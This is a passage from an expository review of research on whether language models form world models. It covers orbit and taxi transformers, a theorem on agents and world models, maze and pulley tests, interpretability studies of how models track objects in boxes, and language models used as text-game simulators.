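where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. To find out what law they followed, the team used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five formulas, among them F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance, and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). A simple comparison program that worked directly from the masses, positions and velocities led the same search to Newton's law every time.

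A search that must return a short formula will return one even for erratic numbers. The five odd formulas are therefore better evidence that the network follows no single law than that it follows these five formulas.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that much of the failure came from how the data were encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbors, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers plain numbers and added noise to past positions during training. A network given 100 past positions represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, and one given only two did the same for the force.

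The first of these networks had learned Johannes Kepler's description of orbits, and the second had learned something closer to Isaac Newton's. The Keplerian network made better predictions. A network that lacks Newton's law may therefore have another compact model of the same motion, although Liu and colleagues tested this only with probes. Their method for getting a network to learn Newton's law doesn't carry over to stories. Two positions are enough to continue an orbit, but a reader can rarely tell what is in the box from the last two sentences of a story.

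### A theorem that seems to say the opposite

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The paper presents this as an answer to Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour does not require one.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state in full, and that the probabilities of what follows each action never change. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other and that there are at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ, meaning its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

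Under these conditions, someone who sees only how the agent acts on different goals can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, goals with 51 subgoals give an error of at most 0.11, and goals with 501 give at most 0.03. The method offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For a worn key that turns in its lock only some of the time, the goals could be "it turns at most 30 times in 100 tries" and "it turns more than 30 times". A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so varying the threshold of 30 and seeing where the agent's choice switches shows how often the key turns.

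Richens and colleagues prove that their result does not extend to short-sighted agents. If an agent is optimal only for goals that its next action must achieve, we can learn nothing about the probabilities from its behaviour. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the taxi results, because the taxi models don't meet its conditions. Driving to one destination counts as a single subgoal however many turns it takes, and with n = 1 the formula sets no limit on the error. The competence condition is also stricter than it looks, because streets involve no chance, so a fixed way of driving either always reaches a reachable goal or never does. One failure therefore makes δ equal to 1. An agent that met the condition in Manhattan, with goals of two or more subgoals, would encode the map without error, since P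 would always be 0 or 1 and the bound would be zero. Vafa's team proved something similar, that exactly correct predictions recover the automaton. Both results concern perfect performance in a world without chance, while the taxi models were only nearly perfect on a narrow task.

Whether an agent that performs almost perfectly must have a coherent world model depends on how varied its goals are. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet a simplified version of their method still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. Conversely, models trained on efficient routes fail at detours, which require routes from places that an efficient driver never visits.

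The theorem supports weaker conclusions about fiction, because a story reveals only part of its state and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent has to learn about hidden facts. Their result also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Mazes and pulleys

General-purpose language models have also been inconsistent on problems about space and mechanics. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, which the project's website, *SpatialBench*, lists as a workshop paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They gave the models the same mazes in two text formats. One lists every pair of connected cells, and the other draws the maze as rows of characters, with a symbol for each wall. The table gives the percentage of 50 mazes solved when the models used a chain of thought,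 which is text that a model writes before it answers.

| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, drawing | 9×9, list | 9×9, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

Changing the format doesn't change the maze, so a model that built the same internal map from both formats should do about equally well in each. Three models did noticeably better in one format than the other, while GPT-5-mini did about equally poorly in both. Without a chain of thought, Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved none of the 5×5 mazes in either format.

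The numbers should be treated with some caution, partly because an answer counted as correct only if it matched one reference path exactly, even though the mazes contain loops and can have several good routes. The sample drawing printed in the paper also has no open route to its exit, so the drawings may not have matched the lists faithfully. Finally, a model may misread a drawing and still reason coherently about the maze as it read it.

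The same study asked the models four questions about distances in a maze, the last of which repeated the first. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini worked out the answer again in full, and the team takes this as a sign that models do not build up spatial knowledge. That inference is weak, because recalculating an answer is wasteful but coherent, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 did refer back to its earlier analysis.

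The pulley experiments distinguish a rule of thumb from a model of the mechanism more clearly. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) described pulley systems to language models in TikZ, a diagram-drawing code, and asked for the mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The correct answers ranged from 1 to 5. The best of four models, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, was exactly right 26 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five values. The estimates rose with the number of pulleys and were mostly unaffected by irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope. Counting pulleys is a sensible shortcut because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage.

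Robertson and Wolff then paired each working system with a useless one that had the same number of pulleys, so that counting pulleys would not help, and asked the models which had the greater mechanical advantage. When the parts of the useless system were scattered at random, the models chose correctly 81 percent of the time on average. When the parts were connected but transferred no force to the weight, the two models still available for testing (GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus) did no better than chance, at 51 percent, so they could not follow the force along the rope.

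### Do small models tell us anything about large ones?

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on narrow data, so it may not apply to large language models. The orbit transformer was trained on no text about gravity, while a chatbot's training data includes Newton's law many times. The taxi models improved with more varied routes and further training, and general models have far more varied data and far more training. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that large language models can learn how roads connect from descriptions of journeys in a simulated city, and can then plan routes between places that the descriptions did not link. The models' internal representations also matched the layout of the city. However, the taxi models had passed both kinds of test, since they produced valid routes between new endpoints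 and a probe could read locations from their internal representations. These results alone therefore cannot establish coherence.

Vafa's 2024 study also tested eight large models directly, using puzzles about how three people are seated. The state in these puzzles, like a story's information state, is the set of arrangements that fit the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. The highest score among the eight was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

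In a small trial from the 2025 study, the reasoning models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at predicting the missing gravitational forces in each solar system from ten known values. Nobody had told them that the numbers were forces, so the trial tested whether they would recognize the law of gravitation unprompted. The poor results don't show that the models couldn't apply the law.

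The reply is therefore right about the limits of these numbers. A compression score of 0.10 for a network trained on taxi routes does not estimate how coherent a chatbot is, and the large models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025. But the reply does not show that good prediction proves a coherent world model. While the box is shut, the same next word can follow whether or not the key is inside, however large the model is. Only a test in which someone opens the box can show whether the model has kept track of the key.

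## How do language models keep track of objects in a text?

Entity tracking means keeping account of where things are and what condition they are in as a text proceeds. Realizing that Anna's box is empty is a small example. In 2026, researchers reported that language models with about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) make almost no mistakes at this in short stories. Another team found in the same year that models of up to that size do not keep a running record of where things are. Both findings can be true, because a model can also work out where something is only when that information is needed.

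### From beakers to boxes

Belinda Li and colleagues published an influential early result on two models, BART and T5, in their 2021 study with the key and the chest. One set of texts described seven beakers of colored liquid and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. Both models have an encoder, which takes in the whole text at once, so later sentences can affect the activations of earlier words. A linear probe applied to the activations of the words that first described a beaker identified the beaker's final contents about 75 percent of the time. It got all seven beakers right in 14 percent of cases for T5 and 8 percent for BART.

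The team also edited the activations, combining those from two texts that described emptying different beakers to represent both beakers as empty. T5 then produced a next instruction that suited two empty beakers 75 percent of the time, compared with 38 and 29 percent with the unedited activations from the two texts.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, showed that most of the probe's success came from easy cases. An instruction affects at most two beakers, so 63 percent of the beakers in the test still had their original contents. Another 25 percent had become empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held. The probe was right in 87 percent of these easy cases and in 3 percent of the rest. A similar objection applies to the editing experiment because it involved only emptied beakers.

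Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task to rule out such shortcuts. A text lists the contents of seven numbered boxes and then gives up to 12 instructions to put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. For example, if a book moves from Box 1 to Box 2, which already contains an apple, the model has to complete "Box 2 contains" with both objects and no others. A program picks the objects at random from 100 common nouns, so knowing where things are usually kept doesn't help. Kim and Schuster break down the results by how many instructions affected the box, since a model can answer correctly about an untouched box by copying from the opening list.

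GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained mainly on ordinary text, and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the original contents. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a program that guessed among the objects mentioned with the box. Even after seven changes to a box, GPT-3.5 listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time.

Training on computer code seemed to help GPT-3.5 keep track of objects. Kim and Schuster compared three versions of GPT-3.5, all trained on code as well as text, with three versions of GPT-3, and every GPT-3.5 version did better. One of the GPT-3.5 versions had not been trained on human feedback, which made feedback a less likely explanation. They speculated that models learn tracking from code because programmers have to keep track of the values of variables.

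*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they had extra training on code. The code versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters clearly outperformed the originals, as did the code version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. The gains were small for the 7-billion version of Llama 2 and for Google's Gemma. Extra training on mathematics helped little or not at all. The best model, the 70-billion Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, was right about 65 percent of the boxes that had changed at least once.

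### People and models read the same stories

Few people could do the boxes task in their heads, so it is a poor way to compare models with ordinary readers. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) replaced it with short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Mia puts a pen in a small box, moves a coin from a drawer to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts it in the small box. The task is to say where the coin is.

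The stories had five levels of complexity. At the first level, one object goes into one place. At the second, it moves once. The third has two objects and three places. The fourth (Mia's) has three objects whose movements interleave, and the fifth has four objects and four places. Drożdż and Heilbron tested 48 people on the first four levels. Participants had up to 40 seconds to read a story and then 15 seconds to answer a question about it. They supplied the answer themselves for half of the stories and chose between two answers for the other half.

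People were right 87 percent of the time at the first level of complexity and 65 percent at the fourth when they had to supply the answer. When they could choose an answer, accuracy fell from 89 to 76 percent. Longer stories also give people more time to forget, so the researchers varied how early in the story the object appeared. This made no significant difference, but complexity still did.

Each story had two possible continuations, one in which the character picks up the object from where it is and one in which she picks it up from somewhere else. The continuation that a model gave the higher probability counted as its choice. Drożdż and Heilbron tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of models that the public can inspect in full. Accuracy rose from 54 percent with 70 million parameters, barely better than guessing, to 90 percent with 12 billion. Models with 410 million parameters matched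 human accuracy and, like people, did worse on more complex stories. Two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, scored close to 100 percent at every level of complexity, both on this comparison and when they had to name the object's location.

The result for the large models is convincing. Replacing the objects with invented words or with absurdities such as a volcano changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models could not have relied on where things are usually kept. The result for the small models is weaker. In several of the printed examples, the wrong continuation has the character take the object from a place the story never mentioned. For instance, after a story about a box, a drawer and a bag, she takes the pen from a basket. A model could reject this continuation just by assigning higher probability to words that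 have already appeared. The Pythia models also did no better than chance when they had to name the place, but models not trained to answer questions often do badly at that for other reasons.

The comparison with people also needs care, because participants read the story before they saw the question, whereas a model can use every word of the story after the question arrives. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text once they knew the question. But Drożdż and Heilbron left out anyone who scored below 50 percent on a task, which raised the human averages.

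The study also suggests that specialized training on code is less important than it seemed, since Pythia learned mostly from ordinary language. It doesn't show that models can do without code, because the training data for Pythia and for OLMo 2, the other family tested at several sizes, included some. The boxes task may rely more on what models learn from code, because a model has to list everything in a box, while in the stories it only has to locate one object.

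### How a model ties an object to a place

Suppose a text reads "The key is in the box. The letter is in the drawer." To answer a question about where the letter is, a model has to represent which object is in which container, as well as the four things themselves. Researchers call linking items in this way "binding."

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models bind things by adding a shared tag to their activations. Their texts stated, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. If e is the person and a the country in pair number k, the activations are approximately

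Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)  and  Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The f terms represent the person and the country. The b terms are the tags, which depend only on the pair's number. To determine where Bob lives, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters by swapping only the tags on the two countries. Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they also swapped the tags on the people, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97 percent. Adding random numbers in place of the tags had almost no effect.

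In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) later traced how Llama-7B uses such tags to find an answer in a version of the boxes task where nothing moves. They identified 72 attention heads, the components through which one token draws on the activations of earlier ones. With all other heads disabled, the model was still right 66 percent of the time, as accurate as with every head active, compared with 14 percent for guessing. Most of the 72 heads pass along the object's position in the text, something like "the third object mentioned". The model retrieves the object's name only at the last step.

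Further training on arithmetic raised accuracy on this task to 82 percent, mostly by improving the same heads. But when Kim and colleagues gave one of these arithmetic models the full boxes task, it was right only 6 percent of the time about boxes whose contents had changed, compared with 4 percent for the original Llama-7B. So a model can get better at looking things up without getting noticeably better at following changes.

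In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) showed that finding a position and fetching a word are separate steps in Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The researchers ran the model on another story in which the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. They then copied the final token's activations from that run into the original run.

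When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". That was wrong for both stories, but it was the first drink in the original story, so they had copied a pointer to the first drink. When they copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then it had already retrieved the word. The team calls this kind of retrieval a lookback. Their explanation is that a model cannot predict which questions will come, so it makes sense to store information beside the words it concerns, with something like an address attached, and retrieve it when needed.

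Position alone is not reliable in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a list of 20 groups of items, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, the position signal became blurred and accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers. Models relied more there on two other mechanisms. One finds the word from the question and retrieves the item bound to it, and the other follows a pointer directly to the answer. A formula combining all three mechanisms reproduced the models' predictions with 95 percent agreement.

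### Looking for a running record

Tang and colleagues studied what happens when an object moves, which none of these binding experiments did. They tested Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B on the boxes task. A model might update its representation of every box after each instruction. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) calls this hypothesis a "global state update" and compares it to the mental simulation that some psychologists think readers perform. Alternatively, a model might make no such updates until it is asked about a particular box.

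To distinguish them, Tang and colleagues trained two sets of probes on the last word of an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The global probes had to identify which of the seven boxes, if any, held each object. The local probes only had to identify whether each object was in Box 1. If the model kept a running record, both sets should have worked. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes in CodeLlama-13B were right less than 30 percent of the time (chance was about 12 percent). The local probes were right almost 90 percent of the time (chance was 50 percent). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

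The model might have recorded the contents of the other boxes elsewhere, perhaps at the instructions that changed them. The team therefore probed the box numbers in each instruction for what the box contained at that point. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found 29 percent of the objects in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted were actually there. At the end of the question, these figures were 63 and 57 percent. A box's contents are thus much easier to read from the model after a question about that box.

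A model could also process the changes in order after the question arrives. Its early layers would represent the box's original contents, and later layers would represent the effects of each instruction in turn. Tang and colleagues tested for this by training probes to read the earlier states of the box. Processing in order should have made the oldest state clearest in the earliest layers, but all the states were clearest in about the same layers. The model seems to gather the relevant facts in parallel and combine them.

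Failed probes are weak evidence by themselves, as Dokme and Heck's dialogues showed. Tang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They studied the parts of the network that carry out each instruction and used what they learned to predict mistakes that nobody had tested for.

### Putting an object into a box

Suppose a peach is in Box 1 and the text continues, "Put the watch into Box 1. Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, the watch reaches the answer through four groups of attention heads:

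1. At the box number in the instruction, heads in early layers link the watch to Box 1.
2. At the box number in the question, heads in the middle layers look back to the earlier mention of Box 1 and pick up the position of the watch.
3. At the final word, "the", other heads take over that position from the box number beside it.
4. In later layers, a last group uses the position to find the word "watch" and raises its probability as the next word.

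Information about the peach travels by a parallel route from the sentence that first described Box 1. The two routes share many attention heads in the last two steps and few in the first two, but they represent positions in the same way. The model therefore handles "put" by using ordinary binding a second time. It stores the two objects at separate places in the text rather than revising an earlier list that contained only the peach, and it has to retrieve both to answer the question.

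On texts with a single "put" instruction, the first object CodeLlama-13B named was correct 91 percent of the time, but its complete list was correct only 19 percent of the time. It usually listed either the original objects or the ones added later, and rarely both.

### Taking an object out

Removal is harder to explain because the model has to leave something out. Tang and colleagues compared how highly CodeLlama-13B ranked an object as the next word with and without an instruction to remove it. The instruction lowered the object's ranking, though less strongly when the object had been in a different box from the one in the question.

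The team traced the effect to what they call a remove tag. After an instruction to remove a jar from Box 2, the activations at the word "jar" include a signal that the jar has been removed. When the team erased this signal in an early layer, the model listed the jar again and still named the other objects in the box. A probe could find a similar signal at the box number, but erasing that one changed nothing. The tag that affects the answer is therefore attached to the object and has no effective link to a particular box, so it suppresses the jar in every box.

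This usually gives the right answer in the boxes task because no two objects are alike, so a jar removed from Box 2 isn't in any other box. But the tag should cause errors when the object in the instruction and the object in the question have different histories. Suppose Box 0 contains a pill and Box 3 contains a hat, and the next instruction is to take the hat out of Box 0. What does Box 3 contain now?

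The hat was never in Box 0, so the instruction changes nothing and the hat should still be in Box 3. The ordinary lookup does lead from Box 3 to the hat, but the word "hat" in the instruction has acquired a remove tag. This tag lowers the hat's rank as an answer, so the model may name another object or none. In 300 such texts, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the object 84 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 49 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues also tested two other situations. The table shows how often each model left out an object it should have named.

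| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hat from a box it was never in | 84% | 49% |
| Remove a pill from one box while another box also holds a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove a peach, then put it into another box | 62% | 1% |

The hat is a less clear case than the two pills, because a cooperative reader might take the instruction to imply that the hat had somehow got into Box 0, which would leave Box 3 empty. The error with the pills can't be explained this way. Stories often contain similar objects, and if Anna and her brother each have a key, losing one should not make the other disappear.

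Erasing the tag corrected between 59 and 74 percent of the errors in the first two situations, which supports the explanation. In the peach situation, where the model also has to register that "put" came after "remove", erasing the tag corrected only 24 percent of the errors in the smaller model and 50 percent in the larger.

The tag can't fully explain Llama-3.1-70B's behavior. If it always suppressed a removed object, the model would never name the returned peach, yet the model failed to name it in only 1 percent of the texts. Tang and colleagues found signs of a second mechanism that depends on the box but is too weak to override the tag. They could not trace the complete circuit for removal.

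Another reservation is that Tang and colleagues ran most of their experiments without giving the model any worked examples. Without them, even Llama-3.1-70B named the full contents of a box correctly only 29 percent of the time after one change. With two worked examples, it was right 91 percent of the time after one change and 57 percent after seven. Worked examples also altered some of the effects of removal in CodeLlama-13B. A model that is performing well may therefore use a partly different mechanism from the one Tang and colleagues described.

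Many of CodeLlama-13B's errors came from failing to answer "nothing" when a box was empty, a weakness that bears directly on Anna's box. The lookup process is good at finding objects, but there are none to find in an empty box.

### Right answers without a stored state

A model that gathers facts only when asked can do very well on Drożdż and Heilbron's stories. The whole story is still in the context window when the model is asked about Mia's coin, and every move names the place where the object ends up. The model has to find the last place bound to the coin, but it doesn't need to have represented where the coin was while it was processing the sentences about the wallet.

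The stories also avoid the situations in which the remove tag causes problems. Whenever Mia takes something out, she puts it somewhere else, and no two objects are of the same kind. Near-perfect accuracy on such stories is therefore compatible with the mechanism Tang and colleagues found, but doesn't show that a model used it. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their tests cannot identify the method a model uses, and suggest looking next for the known circuits in natural stories.

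Llama-3.1-70B was right most of the time on the boxes task when it had worked examples, so the errors on that task don't show that the models fail to track objects. Together, the two studies establish only that a correct answer at the end of a text is evidence that the model can determine the state at that point. Such an answer doesn't show whether any record of the state existed beforehand.

### Does a rebuilt state count as a world model?

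There is a good case that a model can have a world model even if it works out an object's state only when needed. A bank that calculates a balance from a list of transactions whenever a customer asks tracks the money just as well as one that stores the total. When CodeLlama-13B has to predict what is in Box 1, it does form a representation of the contents. New instructions can change that representation, and it helps predict the next word, which is what a world model is supposed to do. Storing facts beside the words they concern may even be the better strategy for a network that cannot go back and revise its earlier activations. People don't always maintain a full account either, and Drożdż and Heilbron point to research showing that readers often settle for a shallow, "good-enough" understanding.

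The case against starts from persistence. Between one question and the next, nothing in the model seems to represent the fact that Anna's box is empty. The context window contains only the sentences from which this follows, so the fact is lost when they drop out. Tang and colleagues note a practical advantage of a running record, which is that the state of any box would be available at once, however many changes there had been. They leave open whether models should learn to keep one or hand the job to an external system. (There are also theoretical limits on how many successive updates a transformer can perform in one pass.)

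Writing a story raises a further problem, because nobody asks the model questions. If it writes "Anna's brother opened the box and found", those words can trigger the lookup as a question would. But if the brother is still on his way home to fetch the key, Anna already has reason to be nervous, even though the scene hasn't mentioned the box yet. A model might still retrieve the fact about the box if the scene makes it relevant enough. Tang and colleagues' tests can't show whether this happens, because they always named the box.

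The delay alone seems a poor reason not to use the term. Othello-GPT also reconstructs its board at every move, and editing that reconstruction changes its moves as expected. But it reconstructs the whole board, because the next move could be anywhere, while CodeLlama-13B reconstructs the contents of only one box. A more serious objection is that a reconstruction models the boxes only if each event affects the right box. A tag that removes the second pill along with the first fails this condition, and this happened in over half of CodeLlama-13B's texts and about a quarter of Llama-3.1-70B's.

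## Can language models simulate and play text adventure games?

In the boxes task, a model reads a fixed list of events and then answers a question that names a box. Interactive fiction is closer to a story. In these text games, a player types actions and the program describes the results. In Zork (1977), the best-known example, the player starts in a field beside a white house, and typing "open mailbox" reveals a leaflet.

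A text adventure program stores the complete state of the game, including where every object is and which doors are locked. Researchers can therefore check any claim about the game's world against a correct record, which an ordinary story doesn't have. As in a story, though, the keys, doors and containers are described in ordinary prose. The player sees only a description of the current room and the result of the latest action, so most of the state is hidden.

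A language model can play a text adventure game, or it can replace the game program and generate the response to each action. Researchers call a model in the program's role a text world model. The two roles require different abilities. A player that forgets where it is or what it is carrying can type "look" or "inventory" and get an accurate answer. A simulator has to produce that answer itself, but it doesn't have to work out how to solve the game's puzzles.

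### Predicting one step

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, were the first to measure how well a language model can do the job of a game's program. They started with 32 small games about everyday or scientific ideas, such as mixing paint or running a bath, and set one aside for worked examples. They modified the games to output the full state at every step as a list of objects and their properties. They then followed a winning series of moves through each game and recorded every valid action one step away from it. The resulting dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, has 76,369 transitions from 31 games.

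The team called a transition dynamic if it changed the state and static if it did not. Dynamic transitions are the better test, because a program that always repeated the previous state would get every static one right. The team also separated an action's direct effects from changes caused by the game's rules. For example, turning on a sink changes it from off to on, and the rules then fill the cup in it.

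GPT-4 received the complete state, the action and the game's rules, and had to predict the complete next state. With rules written by a person, it correctly predicted 59.9 percent of dynamic transitions, its best result for dynamic transitions on this task, and 63.5 percent of static ones. When it had to predict only the direct effects of an action, it got 77.1 percent of dynamic cases right. For changes caused by the game's own rules, it never got more than 49.7 percent right.

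GPT-4 handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. It mostly made errors on properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as a temperature or a camera's aperture. When it had to predict both kinds of change at once, it often missed background changes that it got right when it predicted them separately. Stories need background changes too. If Anna goes into the garden while her bath is running, the bathroom should be wet when she comes back, even if the garden scene never mentions the bath.

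Four of the researchers also did the task themselves, on the five games where GPT-4 did worst, and were right 80 percent of the time. GPT-4 scored about 50 percent on the same transitions, but the team had chosen them to include equal numbers of its successes and failures where possible. The comparison therefore shows that people can do the task, but not how much better than GPT-4 they are in general.

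### How errors compound

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the true state before every prediction. In a real game, a simulator would have to produce a rollout, a sequence in which each prediction builds on the earlier ones. If each step is right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. For GPT-4 on dynamic transitions, this gives

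0.599² ≈ 0.36,  0.599⁵ ≈ 0.08,  0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006.

After ten steps, the chance that the simulated state is still correct is 0.6 percent. Including steps that change nothing would hardly help. GPT-4's best accuracy on these static transitions was 73.9 percent, when it listed only the changes, and ten such steps would leave the state correct 5 percent of the time. A simulator needs about 99 percent accuracy per step to have a 90 percent chance of getting ten steps right, and about 99.9 percent to have the same chance over a hundred steps.

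This calculation assumes that any error ruins the game. But a predicted state counted as wrong if a single property of one object was wrong, and many such errors would never affect the rest of the game. The calculation could also be too optimistic, because a model may be less accurate when it starts from a mistaken state.

### Small models trained as simulators

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models and two small ones they had trained to simulate environments. The models had to predict the text of the environment's next response and whether the task was complete. There were five environments. ALFWorld has household tasks, SciWorld has elementary science experiments, and TextWorld has computer-generated adventures with locked doors and keys. WebShop imitates an online store, and StableToolBench imitates the responses of software tools. The table gives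 the percentage of predictions that matched the real response exactly.

| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
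| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

GPT-5 may have known a good deal about what actions do despite its low scores in the first row. Three examples raised its TextWorld score from 9 to 44 percent. They probably taught it how the game words its responses, since so few examples could hardly have taught it what keys are for. Some of the trained model's advantage must also come from learning the wording, since it was trained on 40,000 recorded games from each of the first three environments and 70,000 from WebShop.

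When the researchers rearranged ALFWorld's rooms or added new types of room, agents (the models that played the tasks) succeeded about as often in the simulator as in the real environment. The trained models had therefore not simply memorized particular houses.

### Replaying the moves in the real game

Yixia Li and colleagues also tested whole rollouts. An agent completes a task inside the simulator, and the researchers then enter the same actions, in the same order, in the real environment. The consistency ratio is

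CR = (success rate on replay) / (success rate when the agent plays the real environment).

GPT-4o, for example, completed 58.0 percent of the real ALFWorld tasks. The actions it chose inside the Qwen simulator completed 57.4 percent of the same tasks, a ratio of 0.99. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio for this simulator was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The team left out StableToolBench because its tasks have only one step.

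The TextWorld figure is surprisingly high. If the simulator matched the real response 70.6 percent of the time at each step, only 3 percent of ten-step rollouts would match throughout. But exact matching is a strict standard. The researchers note that a game can describe the same state in several ways, and a player can still find the right door if the simulator describes the furniture incorrectly. Errors compound only if they affect later steps, so multiplying the match rate across steps overstates the effect of errors when some mismatches are harmless.

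The ratio can also make a simulator look better than it is. An agent that ignored the simulator and typed the same commands as it would in the real game would have a ratio of 1. This matters most in TextWorld, where every agent completed at least 97 percent of the real tasks and may not have relied much on the responses to its commands.

The simulators were trained on games generated by GPT-4o and were often less reliable with weaker agents, whose actions differed more from GPT-4o's. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.49 with a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's games and 0.81 with one trained on the games of four agents. Similarly, the taxi models that had learned only efficient routes failed at detours. People playing an interactive story are likely to try actions that an efficient player would not.

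### Why TextWorld and WebShop are harder

In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including things the player could not yet see. In TextWorld, it received no such description, so it had to predict what was in each new room the player entered, and then keep track of objects, doors and the player's possessions from the earlier text alone.

WebShop's hidden state is a catalog of products. A search for blue shirts has one correct page of results, and a simulator can't infer from general knowledge which shirts the store sells. Yixia Li and colleagues confirmed that this was the main problem by starting rollouts with real search results, which raised GPT-4o's consistency ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

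Much of this difficulty doesn't matter for fiction, because an author can put anything in a cellar that the story hasn't yet described. Exact-match scoring counts the first invented detail as a mistake and doesn't separately measure whether the model stays consistent with it. A model could therefore simulate WebShop badly and still be consistent about a store it invented.

### Would a player do the same thing?

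In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed judging a predicted state by its effect on an agent. For example, a simulated WebShop page might list every product correctly except the one the agent is about to choose. The page would be almost identical to the real one, but the agent could no longer take the action it would have taken on the real page.

To show that common measures miss this, the team removed either the crucial object or irrelevant details from descriptions. A good measure should give a lower score when the crucial object is missing. BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity, did the opposite, giving 0.97 to descriptions without the crucial object and 0.86 to those without the irrelevant details. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also got the order wrong, with scores of 0.82 and 0.47. The team's own measure gave 0.10 and 0.76.

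Their ideal is that the agent should have the same probability of taking each possible action in both states. If h is the history, s the real state, ŝ the predicted state and π the agent's probabilities, then

π(· | h, ŝ) = π(· | h, s).

Since companies rarely reveal all the probabilities of their models, the team uses an approximation. They take the action that a player actually chose next and have a fixed reference model, Qwen3-8B, compute its average log-probability per token, ℓ, in each state. The score is

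R = −|ℓ(ŝ) − ℓ(s)|,

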